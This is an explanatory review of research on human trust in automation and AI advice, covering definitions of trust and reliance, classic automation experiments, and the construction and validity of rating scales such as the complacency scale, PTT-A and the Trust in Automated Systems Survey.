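# Trust in technology and the use of automated advice: rating scales, advice weighting and the quality of judgement

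## What does it mean to trust a machine, and how does that differ from relying on it?

Researchers who study trust in technology work in psychology and human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. They want to know why some people follow a machine's recommendation while others reject it, and whether those who follow it end up with better answers. They use questionnaires to measure how ready a person is to rely on machines, and experiments to see what the person does when a machine offers advice. Everyday English uses the word "trust" for both the feeling and the act.

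In *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026) gave each of 385 people in the UK one description of a patient's symptoms and asked what they would do. The participants could choose emergency care, a doctor's appointment within days, or self-care, which meant waiting to see whether the problem went away. They then read advice on the same case, which the researchers had generated with OpenAI's o3 model, and chose again.

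Trust in a system is a person's view of that particular system and its advice, and it might change with the next case. It differs from the propensity to trust technology, which is a general and fairly stable readiness to rely on machines before meeting any particular one. Reliance is what a person does with a machine's advice, whatever the person feels about it; some authors call it "dependence". Kopka and colleagues measured propensity and trust with questionnaires, and reliance by whether participants switched to the AI's advice, for example from self-care to seeing a doctor. People with a higher propensity tended to trust the advice more, but they switched to it hardly more often than anyone else.

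### Trust as an attitude

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, held under uncertainty and vulnerability, that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals". Nearly all research on trust in automation since then has used this definition, according to Jieun Lee's *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020).

Calling trust an *attitude* makes it a person's evaluation of the machine and leaves the action out. Earlier authors had variously defined trust as an expectation, an intention or the risky act itself. The most widely used definition, published by Mayer, Davis and Schoorman in 1995, made it a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, which is closer to an intention. Lee and See put these definitions in order with a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes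 an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence and reliance is the behaviour, so Lee and See write that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance". For example, an operator who trusts an automatic controller may have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves.

The *agent* may be a person or a machine, provided it acts on someone's behalf, and the *goals* are those of the person who trusts. Someone who needs nothing from a machine has no need to trust it. *Uncertainty* matters because a person who understood the machine completely could work out when to use it; trust guides that decision when the machine is too complex for that. *Vulnerability* means that the person could lose something if the agent fails. The health experiment tests vulnerability only weakly,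 because its participants judged a case on paper and did not risk their own health by following bad advice.

People also sometimes have to rely on a system they do not trust highly, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. Air traffic control is a borderline example. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, noted in its *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) that controllers had come to rely on a conflict alarm with known reliability problems. The guidelines concluded that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limits and can see its benefits. On Lee and See's definition, one could equally say that the controllers relied on the alarm knowing its faults, and leave open how much they trusted it.

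### Where trust in a system comes from

Hoff and Bashir, in *Trust in Automation* (2015), reviewed 101 papers containing 127 studies from 2002 to 2013 and sorted the sources of trust into three layers. Jieun Lee explains each layer. Dispositional trust, or the propensity to trust technology, is a person's enduring tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age, gender and personality. Situational trust depends on circumstances, such as workload and perceived risk, and on the person's mood and self-confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from knowledge of the system. Part of it forms before first use, from the system's reputation and the person's experience of similar machines, and the rest develops during use, as the machine performs well or badly.

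The layers can conflict. A participant in the health experiment might dislike computers in general, have heard good things about this particular AI, and feel unsure about medical matters that day. Their trust in the system at that moment is the combined result. Lee and See expect disposition to matter most when a situation is ambiguous, and less as people gain experience. If they are right, disposition's influence should be about easiest to see when people receive a single piece of advice from an unfamiliar system.

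### Trust and control in a simulated milk plant

According to Eurocontrol's *Guidelines*, research on trust in machines began with Neville Moray's group at Toronto, particularly Bonnie Muir's doctoral work of 1987. Much of this research used a simulated plant for pasteurising milk. As Jieun Lee, who rebuilt the simulation, describes it, raw milk flows from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk between 70 and 85 degrees Celsius goes on to the output vat, cooler milk goes round again, and hotter milk burns and is wasted. The operator tries to produce as much pasteurised milk as possible. Researchers measure reliance by whether the operator sets the pump's rate by hand or leaves the pump on automatic.

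Muir and Moray, in *Trust in automation. Part II* (1996), reported two experiments with this plant in which trust ratings were closely related to use of the automation. Operators used the automation when they trusted it and did the work manually when they didn't. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the machine seemed, and any sign of incompetence lowered it, even one that didn't affect the output. Distrust of one function of a pump spread to another function of the same pump, but not to an independent component. Operators also monitored the automation less when they trusted it more.

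In Muir and Moray's experiments, operators' trust changed very little with experience, with a few exceptions, but a sudden fault can lower trust sharply. In 1992, Lee and Moray had people run a similar plant for 60 trials over three days and rate their trust on a ten-point scale after each trial. The pump failed on trials 26 and 40. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that their trust rose a little while the pump worked and dropped steeply after each fault. Lee and Moray also found that whether operators took over from the machine depended on both trust and self-confidence, meaning their belief that they could run the plant by hand. An operator can trust an automatic pump and still switch it off because they are more confident in controlling it themselves.

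### Misuse and disuse

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley introduced the field's standard terms for the ways people go wrong with automation. Misuse is relying on a machine too much, so that people fail to monitor it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. Managers and designers commit abuse when they automate a job without regard to what is left for the human. Lee and See give an example of misuse from the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. When its automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. As an example of disuse, they describe operators in some paper mills who rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them.

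False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlook how rare the dangerous event is. Suppose a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, and an alarm goes off wrongly in 1% of the hours without a fault. The crew will hear about ten false alarms for every real fault, and may start ignoring the alarm.

Misuse and disuse are faults of reliance. Lee and See call the corresponding faults of attitude overtrust, when trust exceeds what the machine can do, and distrust, when it falls short. Trust that matches the machine's capabilities is well calibrated. It is hard to tell from behaviour whether a person's trust is well calibrated. Parasuraman and colleagues found in 1993 that people missed faults in a highly reliable system, and many readers took this as evidence of complacency. Moray re-analysed the work and objected that checking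 a reliable machine less often is rational, and that even someone who checks at the best possible rate will miss some faults. A missed fault is therefore poor evidence of overtrust unless one also knows how often the person should have checked.

### Judges and advisors

A plant operator hands over a task, whereas the participants in the health experiment received an opinion. Psychologists study how people respond to opinions in the judge-advisor experiment, where a person (the judge) gives an answer, sees an advisor's answer, and then gives a final answer. The advisor may be another person or a machine.

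The first answer makes the design useful. Without it, researchers can't tell whether the advice had any effect, since a participant who picks the advised option might have picked it anyway. Kopka and colleagues could look for reliance in only 146 of their 385 participants, because they had no chance to observe the rest switching towards the advice. When the answers are numbers, a participant can also move part of the way towards the advice. Researchers then report the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first answer to the final answer as a share of the distance from the first answer to the advice.

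People who shift their judgement a long way towards advice may or may not be right to do so. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis stress that it cannot be measured by counting how often people agree with an AI. A person who accepts everything from a mostly correct system will score well on agreement without having distinguished good advice from bad.

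### What a correlation means

Most evidence on propensity, trust and reliance consists of correlations. A correlation, written r, is a number from -1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures rise and fall together across people. Suppose five people fill in a questionnaire on their readiness to rely on machines, and then each receives ten pieces of advice from each of three machines. The invented figures below show how many times each person switched to the advice.

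| Person | Questionnaire score | Switches, machine 1 | Switches, machine 2 | Switches, machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Ben | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Cara | 3 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Dan | 4 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Eve | 5 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Correlation with score | | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The first correlation is based on how far each person's score is above or below the average of 3, multiplied by how far their number of switches is above or below the average of 6. Ann is 2 below on both, which gives 4. The five products add up to 16. If the switches had risen in perfect step with the scores, the total would have been 20, so the correlation is 16 divided by 20, or 0.8. The square of a correlation is the share of variance that the two measures have in common, which is 64% for machine 1, 25% for machine 2 and 1% for machine 3. Even at a correlation of 0.5, the score is only a rough guide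 to any one person, since Dan scores higher than Cara but switches half as often.

In the health experiment, propensity correlated at 0.53 with trust in the advice but at only 0.07 with switching. Trust in the advice correlated at 0.35 with switching. That figure may somewhat overstate how well trust predicts switching, because participants rated the advice after making their final choice, and those who had just switched had a reason to rate it highly.

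A correlation between trust and use can come from differences between machines as well as differences between people. Muir and Moray report a "high positive correlation" between trust and use, but their operators dealt with automation of differing quality. If everybody trusts a good pump and uses it, and distrusts a bad one and takes over, trust and use will correlate highly even among operators who are all alike. Such a result is good evidence that people respond to how a machine performs, but it doesn't show much about whether people who are trusting by disposition rely on machines more.

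### From questionnaire score to final judgement

Three things must be true for people who trust technology to judge better with a machine's help. Their questionnaire scores must predict how much they trust the particular system, that trust must predict how much weight they give its advice, and giving the advice more weight must make their final judgement more accurate.

Correlations shrink quickly along a chain like this. If propensity affected switching only through trust in the advice, the expected correlation between the two would be roughly the product of the links, 0.53 times 0.35, or about 0.19, which is under 4% of the variance. Kopka and colleagues observed 0.07, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) from -0.10 to 0.23. Their result is therefore consistent with either a weak influence of about the expected size or no influence.

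The last link can even be negative, because giving more weight to bad advice makes a judgement worse. Yet people who readily trust automation can be better than others at noticing when it fails. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, in one condition, people with a strong general tendency to trust automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for the others. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do, but they thought this explanation merited further study.

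## How do rating scales measure a person's readiness to rely on technology?

To compare people who trust automation with people who don't, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman used a rating scale, a questionnaire of short statements about machines. People mark how far they agree with each statement, and the researchers turn the answers into a score. In *Measuring the Propensity to Trust in Automated Technology*, Scholz, Kraus and Miller (2024) found eleven scales for the general readiness to rely on machines and another fourteen for trust in a particular system.

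### Building and scoring a scale

Researchers who build a rating scale usually start with far more statements than they will use. Scholz and colleagues gathered 609 from 52 existing scales, some about trust in machines and some about trust in people. Many concerned something else, such as enjoying a system, and only 315 remained after the first sorting. Four experts rated how well each of these expressed the intended idea. The researchers kept the best, softened some extreme wordings, and wrote new statements for ideas that the old scales had missed. They then had 669 British adults answer the resulting 47 statements. To reach the final 14, they dropped statements whose answers had little to do with the answers to the rest, and statements so similar to another one that they added nothing.

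Dragostinov, Jang and colleagues relied more heavily on expert opinion. They chose statements for a new propensity scale by the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts answers successive surveys until it reaches a consensus. Statistics can't fully replace this judgement, because analysing the answers won't reveal a topic that no statement covers. Researchers who want to use an existing scale can consult *The human-robot interaction scale database*, in which Saad, Roesler and colleagues (2026) list each scale's statements and note where the scale falls short of a guideline on good construction.

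Most of the scales described below offer five answers, from 1 for "strongly disagree" to 5 for "strongly agree". Some researchers offer seven. A few statements usually express distrust, so agreeing with them should lower the score. The researcher reverses the answers to these statements by subtracting each from 6 on a five-point scale, or from 8 on a seven-point scale, then averages the answers to all the statements. The table shows how Fay, an invented respondent, answered six invented statements.

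| Statement | Fay's answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| I tend to trust a machine I have not used before. | 4 | 4 |
| Machines mostly do what people built them to do. | 5 | 5 |
| I would rather do a job myself than leave it to a machine. (reversed) | 1 | 5 |
| It makes sense to rely on machines for help. | 4 | 4 |
| Machines let people down when it matters. (reversed) | 3 | 3 |
| I feel at ease leaving a task to a machine. | 3 | 3 |

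The scores add up to 24, so Fay's average is 4.0. Some researchers report the sum instead. In *Can I Get a Second Opinion?*, a dissertation on trust in automated medical screening, Hass (2019) scored a six-item scale from 6 to 30.

Reversed items protect scores against some people's tendency to agree with whatever they read. Someone who answered 4 to everything would score 4.0 on a scale without reversed items, 3.3 on Fay's scale, and 3, the midpoint, on a scale with equal numbers of reversed and unreversed items.

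The average person may not score at the midpoint of a scale. When 475 online workers answered a real six-item scale in this format in 2019, they averaged 3.92. If Fay had scored 4.0 on that scale, she would have been about as trusting as most of them, although she agreed with nearly every statement favourable to machines. Scores from different formats also need converting before comparison. An average of 4.0 on a five-point scale corresponds to 5.5 on a seven-point scale, because both lie three quarters of the way up.

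### What Cronbach's alpha shows

Researchers ask several questions because the answer to any single one depends partly on its wording and partly on chance. Averaging helps only if the items have something in common. Cronbach's alpha is the usual measure of this internal consistency:

alpha = k / (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items, and the variance measures how widely people's scores are spread. If the answers to different items are unrelated, the variance of the total equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, the totals vary more and alpha rises towards 1.

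Suppose a scale has six items, each with a variance of 1, and every pair of items correlates at 0.4. The item variances add up to 6, and each of the 15 pairs adds 2 × 0.4 to the variance of the total score, bringing it to 18. Alpha is then 6/5 × (1 − 6/18), or 0.80. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman (1993), in *Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, cite the conventions that an alpha of 0.7 is adequate in early research and that a widely used scale should reach 0.8.

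Alpha also depends on the length of the scale. When the correlation between items is 0.4, three items give an alpha of 0.67 and twelve give 0.89. A high alpha can therefore come from many loosely related items, or from a few that repeat the same question in slightly different words.

A modest alpha is not much of a worry on a very short scale. GESIS's *Interpersonal Trust Short Scale (KUSIV3)* measures trust in other people with three items. Its alpha is 0.67, but its retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions, is 0.78. Retest reliability is arguably more important for a disposition, which should persist over time, and alpha can't measure it because alpha is calculated from a single sitting.

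A high alpha also does not show that all the items measure the same thing. Suppose ten items form two groups of five, with correlations of 0.6 within each group and none between the groups. The scale measures two unrelated things, but its alpha is still 0.78. Researchers look for such groups with factor analysis, which finds sets of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together.

Finally, people may give consistent answers to questions about the wrong thing, so researchers validate a scale against other measures. Its scores should correlate with measures of similar things, but not so closely that the new scale is redundant. They should also predict something that a person's readiness to rely on technology ought to influence.

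### The first complacency scale

Singh and colleagues published the Complacency-Potential Rating Scale in 1993 to measure attitudes, such as overconfidence in automation, that might lead a pilot to stop checking it. They called these attitudes a *potential* for complacency because they expected complacent behaviour only when the attitudes coincided with other conditions, such as tiredness or a heavy workload.

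The scale began as 100 statements, from which four readers familiar with reports of aviation incidents picked 20. Sixteen count towards the score, and the other four are fillers that help to show whether people are answering carefully. Many items concern everyday machines, for example "I feel safer depositing my money at an ATM than with a human teller". Scores can range from 16 to 80, and the 139 American undergraduates who took part averaged 57.7.

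Singh and colleagues reported an alpha of 0.90, and a retest reliability of 0.87 among the 44 students who filled in the scale again three months later. The alpha is hard to reconcile with their factor analysis. For 16 items to reach 0.90, they must correlate at about 0.36 on average, and the strongest factor must then account for at least 40% of the variance in the answers. The strongest factor they found accounted for 19%, which limits alpha to roughly 0.72. The online workers' answers in 2019 gave a similar alpha of 0.74 for the 12 items that the original paper lists in full.

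Singh and colleagues also divided these 12 items into four groups, labelled confidence, reliance, trust and safety, and reported alphas between 0.82 and 0.95 for them. In the 2019 sample, alpha was 0.71 for confidence and between 0.34 and 0.39 for the other three. Researchers should therefore be careful about using one group on its own, as Hass did with the three trust items.

The initial validation did not test the scale against behaviour. Scores correlated at only 0.05 with a questionnaire on attitudes towards using microcomputers for planning and decisions, and the researchers took this as a sign that the scale measures something more specific than liking computers. Some items are now dated, since they ask about library card catalogues and programming a video recorder.

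### General trust in machines

In 2011, McKnight and colleagues drew on information systems research to divide the disposition to trust technology into two parts. "Faith in general technology" is a belief about what technologies are like. Its four items include "I believe that most technologies are effective at what they are designed to do". "Trusting stance" is a policy that a person follows regardless of those beliefs, and its three items include "I usually trust a technology until it gives me a reason not to". Someone might think most software is mediocre but still trust each new program at first, because checking everything would take too long. McKnight and colleagues tested their questionnaire on users of the spreadsheet program Excel, so they could relate both parts to trust in one product.

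The psychologist Stephanie Merritt's Propensity to Trust Machines scale, which dates from 2011, combines the two ideas. Merritt, Heimbaugh and colleagues used it in their study of implicit attitudes towards automation, *I Trust It, but I Don't Know Why* (2013). One of its six items, "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", is nearly identical to McKnight's. Another, "For the most part, I distrust machines", is reverse-scored.

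The online workers' answers to Merritt's six-item scale had an alpha of 0.89, and a factor analysis supported treating the items as a single scale. Their scores correlated at 0.54 with scores on the old complacency scale, so the two scales share 29% of their variance. That is a lot for questionnaires worded so differently, but the scales are not interchangeable.

### Expecting machines to be perfect

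In 2002 Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that some people expect automation to be nearly infallible, and that these people lose more trust than others when it makes a mistake. In 2015 Merritt's group turned this idea into a ten-item questionnaire called the Perfect Automation Schema scale. One part measures high expectations, with items such as "Automated systems can always be counted on to make accurate decisions". The other measures all-or-none thinking, with items such as "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken".

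In the 2015 study, only all-or-none thinking predicted how much trust people lost after errors. All-or-none thinking is also largely separate from the propensity to trust machines. Among the online workers, propensity correlated at 0.35 with high expectations and at -0.04 with all-or-none thinking, so people who trust machines readily are no more inclined than others to dismiss a machine after one mistake.

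The scale is weaker than the idea behind it. The reversed items worked poorly in both 2015 and 2019, and Merritt's group dropped them, leaving four items on expectations and three on all-or-none thinking. In the 2019 sample, the two parts had alphas of 0.69 and 0.64, which is low even allowing for their length. Without reversed items, people who agree with everything also score high on both parts. This might be one reason the two parts were much more closely related in 2019 than in 2015.

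### Naming the machine in the question

"Technology" is a vague word, so one respondent may be thinking of a kettle and another of a self-driving car. Jessup and colleagues (2019) tested whether more specific wording would help. They replaced "technology" with "automated agent" in a six-item propensity scale, which had items such as "Generally, I trust technology". Fifty-five people answered both versions and the complacency scale, and then played a betting game with a small humanoid robot.

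The adapted wording had better internal consistency and better predicted how trustworthy people judged the robot to be. With only 55 participants, the size of the advantage is uncertain. Specific wording also has a drawback, as Scholz and colleagues point out. A questionnaire about healthcare robots will probably predict trust in a healthcare robot better than a general questionnaire would, but its scores are harder to interpret for anything else. If the wording becomes specific enough, the questionnaire measures trust in the system rather than a disposition that people bring to it.

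### Willingness to leave a machine unwatched

In 2019 Merritt's group also published a revised complacency scale, in work for which the 475 online workers answered all the other questionnaires. By then researchers had come to think of complacency mainly as a failure to monitor automation when other tasks compete for attention, and the old scale hardly covers monitoring. The ten new items don't name particular devices, and several have people imagine being busy, because the group suspected that otherwise almost everyone would claim to monitor carefully.

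The items fell into two groups. Five concern using automation to reduce workload (for example, "Automation should be used to ease people's workload") and had an alpha of 0.84. The other five concern monitoring (for example, "Constantly monitoring an automated system's performance is a waste of time") and had an alpha of 0.77. The two groups correlated at only 0.14, so the authors recommended treating them as separate scales.

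To validate the scales, researchers asked people how often they would check an automated system in imagined situations, such as riding in a self-driving car when they had a lot to do.

| Scale | Correlation with propensity to trust machines | Correlation with intended checking |
|---|---|---|
| Original complacency scale | 0.54 | -0.08 |
| Revised scale, workload items | 0.56 | -0.07 |
| Revised scale, monitoring items | 0.16 | -0.38 |
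| Propensity to trust machines | | -0.15 |

People who thought monitoring unnecessary expected to do less of it. This only weakly supports the monitoring items, because both questionnaires cover much the same thing and neither involves watching a real machine. The small correlations are more informative. People who trust machines in general are only slightly more inclined to leave them unwatched, and the monitoring items correlated at 0.05 with the original complacency scale. These results make it less puzzling that the trusting group in the 1993 experiment missed fewer failures than the others.

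### The PTT-A scale

Scholz and colleagues named their 2024 scale PTT-A, for "propensity to trust in automated technology". They wrote every item in two versions, one about humans and one about "automated technological systems", to find out whether trust in machines has the same structure as trust in people. The items cover beliefs about competence, benevolence and integrity, as well as McKnight's trusting stance. Scholz and colleagues also added the good feeling that some people get from trusting. One competence item in the original pool was "Automated technological systems are very capable".

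When asked directly, participants thought about 35% of the items on benevolence and integrity could not be answered about machines. The researchers kept those items because the answers to them followed the same pattern as the rest. The four kinds of item correlated so closely with each other, at a median of 0.78, that a single score works well for all of them.

The full pool of 47 items had an alpha of 0.96, partly because it is so long. The 14-item scale correlated at 0.96 with the general factor behind the whole pool, and a six-item short form correlated at 0.92, so researchers lose little information by using the shorter versions. When people answered the 14 items again about a year later, their scores were fairly stable, comparable to scores for the personality trait of agreeableness.

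For validation, participants watched videos of two robots, each under a minute long. They rated their trust in the robots on the Trust in Automated Systems Survey and also rated whether they would want to use them. PTT-A predicted both ratings better than trust in people did. Adding it to predictions that already took trust in people into account explained another 1 to 17 percentage points of variance, depending on the outcome. If Lee and See are right that disposition matters less with experience, the scale may predict less well once people have used a machine for some time.

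### Enjoying technology and approving of AI

Questionnaires about affinity for technology are easy to confuse with propensity scales. Franke and colleagues' nine-item Affinity for Technology Interaction scale (2019) measures how much people enjoy engaging closely with technology, with items such as "I like to occupy myself in greater detail with technical systems". People who score high on it also tend to score higher on PTT-A. But an engineer may enjoy taking systems apart and trust few of them after seeing how they fail, and many people rely on their phones without being interested in how they work. PTT-A explained between 1 and 8 percentage points of variance beyond what affinity explained, so the two overlap only partly.

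The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale measures whether people approve of AI. Schepman and Rodway (2023), in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)*, confirmed that it has two parts. The positive part covers AI's benefits, the wish to use it and excitement about it. The negative part covers worries, with items such as "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister". Schepman and Rodway reverse the scoring of the negative part, so a high score on either part means a favourable view.

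Some of the worries concern trust, such as the belief that AI systems make many errors, while others concern what organisations do with AI, such as spying on people. Schepman and Rodway argue that attitudes towards AI need their own measure partly because companies and governments, rather than individuals, often decide whether to introduce it. A person could object strongly to those decisions and still follow an AI's directions.

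### Who scores high?

People's disposition to trust machines is moderately correlated with their disposition to trust other people. Scholz and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.45, which means the two dispositions share about 20% of their variance. This is a latent correlation, estimated with a statistical model that removes the effect of measurement error, so the raw scores would correlate somewhat less.

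In the same study, people with high PTT-A scores were on average more agreeable, extraverted and conscientious. They scored lower on the Dark Factor of personality, the tendency to pursue one's own advantage at other people's expense. Most of these traits were linked less strongly to PTT-A scores than to trust in people, which would make sense if sociable traits matter less in dealing with a machine. The researchers had also predicted that fearful and anxious people would be less willing to trust machines, but found no significant relationship.

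The result for extraversion does not carry over to attitudes towards AI, which Schepman and Rodway found were more favourable among introverts. They suggested that introverts may appreciate getting help from an algorithm rather than a person. In earlier research that they review, extraverts were keener on smartphones and collaborative software, while introverts made more use of a system for distributing lecture notes. How extraversion relates to attitudes to a technology seems to depend on whether the technology brings people together or spares them from meeting. When a scale refers only to "technology" in general, respondents decide for themselves which kind they have in mind.

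Studies of attitudes to AI also need to measure general trust in people separately from trust in corporations. In Schepman and Rodway's study, people who generally trusted others were more positive about AI's benefits, while those who distrusted corporations had more negative views of AI overall.

The early scales provide little evidence on age and experience. Singh and colleagues found that complacency potential was lower among older and more educated students and higher among those with more computer experience, but most of the correlations were not significant. Nearly all participants were about 20 years old, so age varied too little to make much difference.

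## Do the scales measure what they are meant to measure?

Researchers usually check a propensity scale by seeing whether it predicts trust in a particular system, and they usually measure that trust with another questionnaire. If the trust questionnaire is flawed, the propensity scale can look much better or worse than it is.

### Too many measures to compare

Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, searched the literature and found thirty ways of measuring trust. These include behaviours, such as taking over from the machine, and bodily signals, such as heart rate. Only sixteen are types of self-report, although McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, later described all thirty as separate scales. One of the sixteen is a catch-all for questions that researchers wrote themselves. These home-made measures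 were the most common, and most consisted of a single question about how far the person trusts the system.

Studies are hard to compare when their scales ask about different things. Suppose one laboratory asks people how dependable an alarm is and finds that the answers predict who responds to it. Another asks how comfortable people feel with an alarm and finds no such link. The results may differ because of the alarms or the people, or only because the laboratories asked different questions.

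Even when their questions concern the same thing, some measures contain more chance error than others. A measure's reliability is the share of its variance that is not due to chance. If researchers measure behaviour perfectly, the correlation they can expect between measured trust and behaviour is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the trust measure's reliability. If the true correlation is 0.5, a long scale with a reliability of 0.9 will give about 0.47, and a single question with a reliability of 0.5 will give about 0.35. A reader could easily conclude that trust mattered less in an experiment that used the single question.

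Kohn and colleagues still see a use for single questions. One item from a well-tested scale often predicts outcomes as well as the whole scale does, and it interrupts people less. They advise researchers to take such items from established scales and name the source. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, are more optimistic. They matched up the terms used in the best-validated questionnaires and concluded that a common model of trust is emerging. Their work should help people compare those questionnaires, but it is of little help with studies that used an untested question.

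### A survey built from words

The most cited questionnaire is the Trust in Automated Systems Survey, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. Many authors call it the Trust in Automation Scale, so it is easy to confuse with a 19-item questionnaire of almost the same name that Körber published in 2019.

The survey has twelve statements about "the system", which people rate from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven are favourable, such as "The system is dependable". Because the statements refer to one system, the survey measures trust in that system, not the propensity to trust technology. In *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998) wrote that they had not set out to measure a general trait. However, they developed the scale from people's ideas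 about automated systems in general, not from experience with a particular one. They thought that a measure of people's general propensity to trust such systems could serve as a baseline for predicting their trust in a particular system.

Jian and colleagues started from the words people associate with trust, whereas earlier researchers had based their questions on theories of it. Seven graduate students of English or linguistics sorted 138 words and contributed others, which left a list of 96. Then 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, and the researchers kept 30. Another 30 people rated the similarity of all 435 possible pairs of these words, but only ten of them did so with machines in mind. The researchers used cluster analysis to group similar words and wrote the statements from the groups. "Cruel" and "harm", for example, became "The system's action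 will have a harmful or injurious outcome".

The step from words to statements is the weakest part of this work. Jian and colleagues turned a group containing "honesty", "promise", "reliability", "trustworthy", "friendship" and "love" into the statement "The system is reliable". They did not report how they chose the statements and did not try them out on anyone. Reviewers for the human-robot interaction scale database judged that the work met six of 13 guidelines for building a scale. They found no definition of trust and no test of reliability or validity.

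Jian and colleagues called the scale "proposed" and suggested validating it by making a system perform worse and checking that people both rate it lower and rely on it less. Many researchers used the scale without waiting for this test. Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?*, found at least 100 reports that used it unaltered.

### A lean towards favourable ratings

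Gutzwiller and colleagues also found that the survey biases people's answers towards positive ratings. If the bias adds half a point to everybody's score, the survey's correlations with other measures stay the same, because each person's score stays the same distance from the average. But the bias makes it harder to judge whether people trust a machine too much, because an average of 5 out of 7 may overstate their trust. It also distorts correlations if it pushes many people to the top of the scale, where their scores can no longer differ.

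The survey has more favourable statements than unfavourable ones, but this can explain only a small bias. Even someone who answered 7 to all twelve statements would score 4.5, half a point above the midpoint of 4, once the researcher had reversed the answers to the unfavourable ones.

### Are trust and distrust opposites?

Researchers who reverse the distrust items and average all twelve assume that distrust is simply a lack of trust. Jian and colleagues thought they had shown this because, when people rated words with machines in mind, the words' average ratings for trust and distrust correlated at -0.95.

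That correlation is across words, though, not across people. It shows that people don't associate a word like "honesty", which they link strongly with trust, with distrust. It doesn't show whether someone who finds a system dependable can also be wary of it. To find out, researchers have to compare how the same people answer both sets of statements about a system.

Several studies suggest that trust scales measure two factors, trust and distrust, rather than one. Spain and colleagues (2008) found both factors in ratings from 60 students who did a monitoring task with an automated aid. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, showed 1,485 people interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI, and a single factor fitted their answers poorly. Wright, Fiore and colleagues (2024), in *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors*,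 analysed 503 completed surveys from six US Army experiments. After reversing the scores on the distrust items, they found that correlations averaged 0.76 among the trust items and 0.64 among the distrust items, but only 0.41 between the two groups.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they concluded that the survey measures one broad thing because its alpha was 0.94 or higher. This argument is weak because the correlations in the Army data also imply an alpha of about 0.94 for the whole survey, despite the gap between the two groups of statements.

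McGrath and colleagues have a stronger case when they warn that the two factors might come from the wording. A careless reader who answers 5 throughout will score 5 on the trust statements and 3 on the reversed distrust statements. Enough people like this would produce two factors even if trust and distrust were exact opposites. Wright and colleagues excluded surveys with identical answers throughout or contradictory answers and still found two factors, so carelessness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. A better test would add unfavourable statements about performance, such as "The system often fails". If the answers to these grouped with answers to "The system is deceptive", the negative wording would probably explain the two factors. If they grouped with answers to "The system is reliable", distrust would seem to be separate from trust.

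There are good reasons to expect trust and distrust to be partly separate. A shopper might think a price comparison site is competent and also suspect that it favours its sponsors. If this shopper answered 6 to all twelve statements, the combined score, which reverses the distrust items, would be 4.3. That is close to the 4.0 of someone with no strong feelings who answered 4 throughout. Researchers who report trust and distrust separately can tell these two people apart, and they can still combine the scores later.

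Wright and colleagues offer some evidence that trust and distrust scores behave differently. In one experiment, people who thought a target-recognition agent made fewer errors had higher trust scores in all four conditions, but significantly lower distrust scores in just one. With only 20 participants, even a correlation of 0.4 would not have been significant, so the different results for trust and distrust could easily be due to chance.

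One of the seven favourable statements, "I am familiar with the system", does not fit well with either group. In the first two studies by McGrath and colleagues, it correlated at only 0.33 to 0.39 with the rest of the survey. This is unsurprising, because people can be very familiar with an unreliable machine.

### Changing the wording

Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify their questionnaires, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers changes to one questionnaire in particular, warns that changing parts of a validated questionnaire can easily undermine its validity.

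A small change to a scale can matter because people judge the same technology differently depending on what it is called. Dropping some of the distrust statements would also change what the combined score means. Other changes may do no harm, or may even help, as more specific wording seemed to do in Jessup's robot study. Researchers can't tell whether a change has helped or done harm unless they test the altered scale, and according to Scharowski and colleagues they rarely do.

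### Testing the survey on AI

McGrath and colleagues ran the kind of test that Jian and colleagues had asked for, but with written descriptions instead of working systems. In each of two studies, 270 Americans read about one AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant that recommends phone plans. The first study varied whether the application had performed well or badly. In one bad version, the assistant had recommended a plan with poor reception and too little data. The second study varied the application's integrity. In one bad version, the assistant listed sponsored plans first without saying so. People rated the good versions 1.5 to 2.5 standard deviations higher, which is a very large difference.

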